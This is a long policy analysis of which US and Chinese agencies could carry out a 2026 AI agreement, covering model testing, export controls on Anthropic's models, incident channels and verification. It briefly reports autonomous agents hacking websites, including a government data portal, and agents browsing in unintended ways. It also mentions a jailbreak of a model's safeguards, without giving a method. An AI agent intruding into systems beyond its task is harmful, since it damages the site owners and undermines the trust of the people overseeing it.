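# Who would carry out an international AI agreement in the United States and China

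## What would an AI agreement ask a government to do?

Governments make international agreements on artificial intelligence, but private companies build and run most of the systems these agreements concern. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported from Washington. In November their presidents also promised "joint guardrails". To carry out such promises, officials have to test AI systems, get information from companies, give companies binding orders, and respond when the other government contacts them. An implementing agency is a domestic body that performs any of these duties for its government. As of December 2026, neither country has publicly settled which of its agencies would implement an AI agreement.

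### Frontier models and the people who understand them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. Because this definition shifts as the technology improves, treaty drafters have looked for a number to use instead. The usual candidate is the amount of computation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a comment on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, describes a band of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. South Korea's rules use about 10²⁶ as a reference point, China's cybersecurity standards committee has a tier near the same mark, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress aims for a comparable level. The band is still a think tank's proposal. It also requires abilities well beyond the previous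 state of the art, and it needs regular review because better algorithms can produce the same ability with less computation.

A high count does not prove that a model is dangerous. To learn what a model can do, somebody has to run an evaluation, which is a structured test of its abilities, including what harm it could help cause. Testers check, for instance, whether a model will deceive or disobey its users, or explain how to build a biological weapon. The results take skill to interpret, because a model that fails to describe a pathogen may lack the knowledge, or may have a safeguard that a cleverer request would get around.

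Most of the people with that skill work for the developers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 analysis of both countries' bureaucracies, says the expertise sits in small teams inside the leading laboratories, and describes AI as the first technology of such importance that governments neither developed nor incubated. The developer also holds the model, the training records and the logs of use, and outsiders see only what the company chooses to show them or what a law requires it to show. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also complained that the corporations that build most advanced systems were not transparent enough. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* advises governments to draw on outside expertise while keeping the decisions for themselves, which is hard for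 a government that cannot check a company's test results.

### Seven tasks

A promise about frontier AI requires a government to intervene in companies, unlike a promise to scrap missiles, which it carries out by giving orders to its own armed forces. Keeping the AI promise involves seven tasks.

A government would have to negotiate the text of an agreement and later interpret it. In September the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference may be harmless, but "superintelligence" has an older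 meaning, a system far beyond human ability, and under that definition the channel would cover almost nothing that exists. Each government needs an office that can state which meaning applies.

Testing models is a separate task. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, and the national laboratories have assessed models from the developer Anthropic in a Top Secret environment to find out whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

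An agreement would also ask a government to collect information from developers and data centres (the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run models). California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report. Both are state laws, so a national government that had promised to pass such reports to a foreign government would need its own way of getting them.

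Issuing binding orders and penalties is a different task from making requests, which a company can decline. In 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used its export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's model Fable 5, out of concern that foreign adversaries could bypass the model's safeguards.

An agreement may also require verification, in which one party or a third body checks that another party is keeping the agreement. A government would both receive foreign inspectors or evidence and check the other side. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit only the largest clusters of chips and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. An agency of the host country would have to get the inspectors access to the company's site and keep them away from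 its trade secrets. For checking the other side, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, suppliers' documents and open sources such as news reports. Much of that is work for an intelligence service and little of it resembles model testing.

Each government would have to send and receive alerts about AI incidents. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out tasks online) hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The office that sends the alert must know enough to explain what happened, and the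 office that receives it must be able to reach whoever would otherwise order a response.

Last, someone has to decide whether the agreement has been breached and how to respond. In October 2026, investigators with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Tencent's AI division replied that some agents had browsed the web in ways it had not intended, that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting. If an agreement had forbidden such conduct, an American official would have had to decide whether to believe the company and whether to protest.

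### Three agreements of rising demand

How much of this work a government takes on depends on what it signs. Three model agreements cover the range.

Agreement A obliges each government to warn the other of serious AI incidents. The channel of September 2026 is a limited start. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the channel ensures either side *can* promptly warn the other. A duty to warn would go further and would need a definition of "incident". Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in comments to the news agency AFP whether the term meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. The GCSP comment proposes a list that includes theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that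 cause harm, failure of biological safeguards and significant loss of control, with a reporting window of about 72 hours. That may suit a company's report to its regulator, but it is far too long for the scare that LaRoche describes, so a serious version of A would probably need a shorter deadline between governments than between company and government.

A therefore depends mainly on interpretation, information from developers, and the alerts themselves. Testers help when officials need to judge how serious an incident is. Binding orders are needed only if developers won't report voluntarily. A involves no cross-border inspections.

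Agreement B requires both governments to have frontier models tested against shared danger thresholds before release. A threshold is a level of ability, for example in finding and exploiting software flaws, above which a developer may not release the model without further safeguards. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would fall short of Agreement B because it would not require anyone to test.

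B would require more than the closest existing American arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and it rejects mandatory licensing. B would need a duty to submit models and a power to hold back any that fail. Secrecy would be another obstacle. According to the Asia Society analysis, the order's benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities is classified because a public threshold could reveal something about American cyber operations. To use the same threshold as Beijing, Washington would have to disclose it. The analysis suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be easier to start with, because neither government wants third parties to gain such abilities. That seems right about the motive, but the NNSA's tests of models for nuclear risks are also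 classified.

Agreement C sets a verified limit on training, such as a ceiling on the computation that any developer may use for a single model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a detailed draft of such a treaty. Its parties would gather their AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that the chips are present and check how they are being used. According to the draft's commentary, large data centres should pose little trouble because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are, but smaller ones would need more domestic supervision. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that many of the ideal technical tools for verification do not yet exist, but argue that physical inspections can often replace them.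 If so, verification would require less new engineering and more administrative work, with more visits to make and more companies to bring into compliance. Under START I, the nuclear arms treaty, inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years.

C has advocates, but its near-term prospects are poor. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments at least to discuss the speed of frontier development. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global AI regulation in November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

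| Task | A: incident warnings | B: testing before release | C: verified limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate and interpret | What counts as an incident | Which models, which thresholds | The limit and what counts towards it |
| Test models | To judge how grave an incident is | The core of the agreement | To revise the limit as methods improve |
| Collect information | Incident reports from developers | Access to unreleased models | Chip counts, sites, training records |
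| Issue binding orders and penalties | Only if voluntary reporting fails | Duty to submit models; power to delay a release | Duty to declare chips; power to stop a training run |
| Receive inspectors or evidence; check the other side | Hardly at all | Exchange of test results | Inspections in both countries; satellite images |
| Send and receive alerts | The core of the agreement | When a released model turns out to be dangerous | When one side suspects a hidden site |
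| Decide on a breach and respond | A concealed incident | A release without a test, or after a failed one | An undeclared site or an oversized training run |

B requires the most model testing, so the work does not increase steadily across every row. C could rely on chip counts and inspections for long stretches and would need model testers mainly when the parties reset the limit.

### The expertise-authority gap

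Few existing bodies are well suited to the tasks in these rows. The Asia Society analysis calls this mismatch the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the bodies that know most about model testing often lack regulatory or political authority, while those with authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models and often have not used their authority within any broader policy process.

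In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluates the leading companies' models under voluntary arrangements and cannot block a release. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, can impose binding rules on companies but does not specialise in testing models.

In China, the internet regulator, CAC, decides which generative AI services may be offered to the public, but the government has not given any institution a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. Several members of CnAISDA, a network of research institutions, test models, but the network has no power over developers.

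A third body may handle the negotiation. Sheehan notes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that a vice minister of China's Finance Ministry reportedly helped set up the AI dialogue, although the ministry has little direct involvement in AI policy.

The gap is a judgement by policy analysts, who still see mistrust and rivalry as fundamental obstacles to cooperation. They use bureaucratic division only to explain why two leaders who want to cooperate may still get nothing done.

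### What a leaders' promise leaves open

On 20 November 2026, after returning from a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. When a reporter in Shenzhen asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, a report by the Czech site iDNES.cz.

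Such a statement commits the leader politically, but it gives no agency a new legal power, budget or right of entry, and it obliges no company to do anything. Leaders can direct their officials, and Trump himself said of China that "whatever President Xi says goes", but a direction has to name somebody and tell them what to do. The September sentences on the incident channel name no agency on either side. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports a separate statement by China's Commerce Ministry that the dialogue belongs to the trade consultations under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent. That identifies who leads the talks, but not who would receive a warning from the other government or find out whether it was true.

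A promise can sound precise and still leave unclear what a government must do. Bessent said on CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These are different obligations, and an officer planning a minor operation would need to know which one applies.

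After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an act in 1998 to implement it. That act and Commerce Department regulations bound American companies to the treaty's terms. Neither the United States nor China has announced a comparable step for the AI promises of September and November 2026.

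## Which US agencies can test frontier AI, and which can give orders?

Four federal bodies test frontier models or help design the tests. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, covers the widest range of risks, and the NNSA covers nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian departments and private operators defend theirs. None of the four can make a developer hand over a model or withhold one from release. The powers that might be used to do so come from statutes Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export control, war production, foreign emergencies and consumer protection.

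### Who does the testing

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The Trump administration later turned it into CAISI and kept most of its duties, as ExecutiveGov, a federal contracting publication, reported. CAISI works under the Commerce Secretary's directives and has no statute of its own, so a Secretary can change its job without Congress. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). By late November the same body appeared on its website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

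NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties but not its headcount or budget. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) had a draft bill that would let the Secretary study whether to make the centre an agency of the department and recommend what extra authority and money it should have.

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated its earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This makes the tests much more informative, because a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell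 what someone who stole the model could get it to do.

CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, and NIST's page lists their main subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The May agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where specialists from other departments can take part. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes.

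CAISI's international duties are poorly suited to carrying out an agreement. According to NIST's page, the centre is to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' models. A Chinese testing body that wanted to compare methods with CAISI would be working with an office whose job includes looking for faults in Chinese products. Cooperation would still be possible, but the centre would need new instructions before it could implement an agreement that binds American companies.

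It would also need settled leadership. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, and then replaced him almost at once with Chris Fall. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department changed its mind while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the administration had ousted Burns after four days, and that many people attributed this to its hostility towards his former employer (Khanna, 2026). Fall had come from the research nonprofit MITRE and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to MeriTalk. He resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman then became acting head while remaining NIST's director,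 and ANSI (2026), the American standards body, still described him as acting head in early September.

The centre also lost some control over what it could publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a June 2026 executive order. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser rather than to the Commerce Department, which suggests he thought the decision lay with the White House.

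The pause was either partial or temporary. CAISI's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked on 24 November for public comments on draft guidance about uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a harmful task. So CAISI still writes voluntary guidance, as it did before the June order.

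Nuclear risks need a different tester because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody produces it. Only people with clearances can write the test questions or grade the answers. The NNSA and the national laboratories have such people, so they did the nuclear testing of Anthropic's models. They can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, but they have no authority over the company that built the model. The Act does let the government ask a court to stop the disclosure of weapon secrets, though, as it did in 1979 against the magazine *The Progressive*. It is unclear how a court would apply this to a model with millions of users.

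The NSA knows how skilled attackers break into networks, partly because it hacks them itself. It is therefore well placed to judge whether a model gives attackers new abilities or only makes known techniques easier to use, but biological and chemical risks are outside its main work. American intelligence agencies have wanted a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*.

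CISA is strongest at defending networks and handling incidents. It can issue binding directives, but only to civilian federal agencies. In 2022 Congress told it to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Those rules could apply to an AI developer if CISA counted the company as such an operator. But they concern attacks on a company's systems, so a developer would not obviously have to report a dangerous new ability that a model showed in testing.

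### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump gave these bodies a common task on 2 June 2026. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA), and Homeland Security (through CISA). They had 60 days to do two things, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department (through NIST).

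They had to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Department of War. The order does not name the Commerce Department, which has the main testing centre, among those the director must consult on that decision. The Commerce Secretary does have a part in the wider consultation, but only as an adviser. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists the secretary's addition as one of two notable changes between the May draft and the signed text.

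The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model in development is "covered". A developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government can choose these partners together. Because the partners get the model before the general public, the government may see it well over a month before most users do. BGR notes that the May draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

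The order covers much less than agreement B would. Its benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the definition. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. As a presidential order, it directs federal departments and creates no duties for companies.

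Lawyers who advise developers doubted that the arrangement would stay voluntary in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use the review period to extract concessions, and pointed out that because the threshold is classified, officials could widen or narrow the review without telling the public. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasted the classified threshold with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria are public. Within ten days of the order, the Commerce Department had used its powers against a company outside any voluntary process.

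### How Commerce restricted two models

A company needs a licence from BIS to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad. It also needs one to pass controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without first publishing a rule.

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model, had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 and had received approval to deploy it, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). No law required that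 approval, and it protected the company only briefly.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard of it. Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Anthropic says nobody told it the reason for the request. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

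The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

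Both grounds are open to challenge. Most users reach the model over the internet and never receive a copy. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that such remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS the power that the letter already relied on. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using the military intelligence rule, which concerns particular countries, to require a licence for every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside.

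The technical basis for the decision is less clear. At a House hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). But Lutnick had credited an evaluation by BIS when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Neither official explained publicly what CAISI had found before the letter went out.

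The seriousness of the flaw is also disputed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the administration's claim that the workaround opened up the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that it exposed only routine defensive work, and that every other model the company tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. The post adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and Anthropic had every reason to share it. But if it is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that its Secretary had treated as inadequate.

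The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but they had no formal say in this decision. Kessler told the committee that an is-informed letter does not need their agreement. That made the decision quick, but it also meant that the NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department, had no guaranteed chance to comment.

CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office joined the talks that followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, he withdrew them altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller system that screens requests, and said that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to DW, Anthropic had also accepted a list of conditions before the controls were lifted, including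 that it proactively detect and address security problems. The company's own commitments include early access for government testers, staff to work beside them, and computing capacity for government research.

The letter worked within hours as a way to stop a dangerous release, but an export control cannot stop an American company from training a model at home or serving it to American citizens. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked its users' identity could keep its domestic service running. Export controls also do not require anyone to test a model or report an incident.

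They still give officials leverage. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government would compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. Mayer Brown noted that another developer announced on 26 June that it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The concern about a soft mandate looks justified, because American officials can get much of what they want from a developer by asking, as long as the company believes that a letter might follow. But that pressure would be weak proof to a foreign government that the United States will keep its word, because the next Secretary may not apply it and a court may take away the tool behind it.

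### What older statutes could add

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to collecting information. It lets the president demand records from companies to assess the industries national defence relies on. President Biden used the Act in his AI order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training activities, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring regular reports but never finalized it, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

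Those reports would supply much of the information that agreements B and C need, and a president could try to revive them without a new law. The Act does not give officials control over the models themselves. The 2023 order required developers to hand over their test results but not to let the government run its own tests, and it did not let officials hold back a model that did badly. The maximum punishment for refusing to supply information is a $10,000 fine or a year in prison, and the fine would be trivial for a large AI company. The Act also restricts disclosure of what companies submit in confidence, so officials would need a presidential finding before they passed a developer's report to Beijing. Another part of the Act lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first, which might secure computing time for testers. Congress has to renew most of the Act every few years,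 which makes it a weak basis for a long agreement.

Emergency economic powers go further, but they mainly cover dealings with foreigners. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from outside the country can block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury's sanctions rest mainly on this statute. Biden's AI order also used it to have the Commerce Department propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreigner rented computing power to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. A president could use the act to cut a Chinese developer off from American data centres, but it would give him little power over an American developer that trains on its own chips for American customers.

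The statute also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer would surely argue that a model's answers are information too. The statute is also an odd fit for carrying out an agreement with China, because a president would have to declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then use it to restrict American companies on China's behalf.

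The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has power over purely domestic conduct. It can order a company to answer detailed questions under oath even when it suspects no offence, and in 2025 it used this power on seven companies that offer companion chatbots. It can also act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. FTC settlements can last 20 years and require regular outside audits, which for a frontier developer would amount to continuing supervision.

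The FTC usually acts after a company has caused harm or broken a promise, and in most cases it cannot fine a company for a first offence under its general power. It also has no national security mission. The FTC could bring a deception case against a developer that publicly promised to test its models for biological risks and then did not. If the developer had released the same model without making any promise, the case would be harder, because the FTC would have to show that the developer's conduct was unfair.

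The June order adds criminal law to these tools by directing the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The main computer crime statute punishes people who act intentionally, so it applies more clearly to a hacker who directs an agent than to a developer whose agent attacks a website unprompted. An incident channel would most often have to deal with the second kind of case.

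None of these statutes imposes a general duty to submit frontier models for testing or grants a general power to stop their release. A president could partly achieve both through export controls, reporting demands and the threat of sanctions. Each of these would have its own legal test and its own agency, and companies could challenge any of them in court.

### The September accord and the October task force

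The administration's next steps relied on companies' consent. On 29 September 2026, executives of leading AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards, according to Outlook India. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), wrote that the industry would effectively police itself as a result.

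The accord gives no agency new power, and a company could leave it without breaking any federal law. The FTC could still argue that a company deceived the public if it advertised audits it never commissioned. The auditors could also help an international agreement by producing evidence the government now lacks about AI models. But the companies would have to let the auditors share that evidence, and a foreign government would want to know who had chosen and paid them.

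Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal effort on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to the charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, his three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks with China, is also a member, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

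The Force has 120 days to report to the president on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Part of the work bears directly on agreement A, the duty to warn. STL.News, citing Reuters, reported that the Force would review how the government learns of AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents, and how it could respond better under existing law. According to Hindustan Times, the charter also includes the question of whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government of such events. This suggests that no general federal duty to do so exists yet.

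A body in charge of the field would need to settle disputes between agencies and make them follow its decisions. In the June case, for instance, it would have had to decide whether CAISI's opinion of the safeguards or Commerce's worry about diversion should prevail. The Force has some of what this requires. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its members are senior enough to influence their own departments. Clayton heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, and Ferguson's agency can demand records from any developer.

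The Force is assigned only to coordinate and recommend. None of its four leaders runs CAISI, BIS or the NNSA, and it has not taken over their powers. Clayton cannot sign an export control letter, because that authority remains with the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy with congressional authorisation. The president can dissolve the group as easily as he made it, so a foreign government may hesitate to treat its chairman as a permanent contact.

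For now, the field has a convenor with good access to the president, which it did not have in June. The report could recommend a firmer arrangement. It could also strengthen the intelligence agencies' claim to test models, which would move more testing closer to the president and make more of it secret.

### What only the states require

California and New York have passed laws that impose duties specifically on frontier AI developers, and no federal statute imposes comparable ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties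 of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

These reports are useful to a federal negotiator, but Washington would have to ask California for them. SB 53 allows but does not require California's officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, and the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot force state officers to run a federal programme. California's 15-day reporting deadline would also be too slow for an incident channel.

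The federal government's conflict with the states over AI rules makes such a request harder. The Justice Department has an AI Litigation Task Force, which was part of an earlier Trump order directed at state AI rules, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. If the administration relied on California's reports to keep a promise to China, it would depend on laws that its own lawyers have been told to challenge.

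The state laws may be more useful as a draft for a federal statute. Congress could copy their definition of an incident, shorten the deadline and name a federal office to receive the reports. SB 53 already lets the state accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule in place of the one it requires. Developers that operate in California have had to build a reporting system anyway, so a similar federal duty would add little burden.

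The table shows each body's current powers for each of the seven tasks. A dash means the body has no evident part in that task. The president would make the final decision on a breach, so the last column shows only what each body could contribute.

| Body | Negotiate and interpret | Test models | Collect information | Issue binding orders and penalties | Receive inspectors or evidence; check the other side | Send and receive alerts | Decide on a breach and respond |
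|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Technical advice | Yes, mainly unclassified | What developers offer | No | Tests Chinese models after release | No formal duty | Technical advice |
| NNSA and laboratories | Technical advice | Nuclear risks, classified | What developers offer | No | Technical help | No formal duty | Technical advice |
| NSA | Technical advice | Cyber abilities, classified | What developers offer; foreign intelligence | No; can only designate a model as "covered" | Foreign intelligence | Could detect an attack | Evidence |
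| CISA | – | Helps design the cyber benchmark | Cyber incidents | Civilian federal agencies only | – | Cyber warnings | – |
| BIS | – | Relies on CAISI | Licence applications | Exports and, if courts agree, foreigners' remote access | – | – | Export restrictions |
| FTC | – | – | Can compel reports | After unfair or deceptive conduct | – | – | – |
| Treasury | Leads the talks | Shares the lead on the June framework | Software flaws, through a voluntary clearinghouse | Sanctions with a foreign link | – | – | Sanctions |
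| Super Intelligence Force | Recommends | – | Reviews incident reporting | No | – | – | Recommends |
| California | – | – | Incident reports | Penalties under state law | – | – | – |

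## Which Chinese bodies can test frontier AI, and which can decide?

China's internet regulator, the CAC, can keep a generative AI service from the public until it passes a review, a power no US agency routinely has. But the CAC designed the review mainly to catch political content, and the institutes that test Chinese models for dangerous abilities cannot stop a release.

### Why ministries bargain in a one-party state

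Chinese ministries belong to the State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang. The Chinese Communist Party ranks above the State Council. Xi Jinping and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee lead the Party, partly through Party commissions. Each commission is chaired by a top leader and directs the ministries in one policy field. According to Sheehan, nearly all of China's AI regulations come from the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC, which is the economic planning commission. The leaders and Party commissions above them set the direction and approve the results but seldom work on the details. Some Party commissions use a government body as their office. The CAC, for example, is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs.

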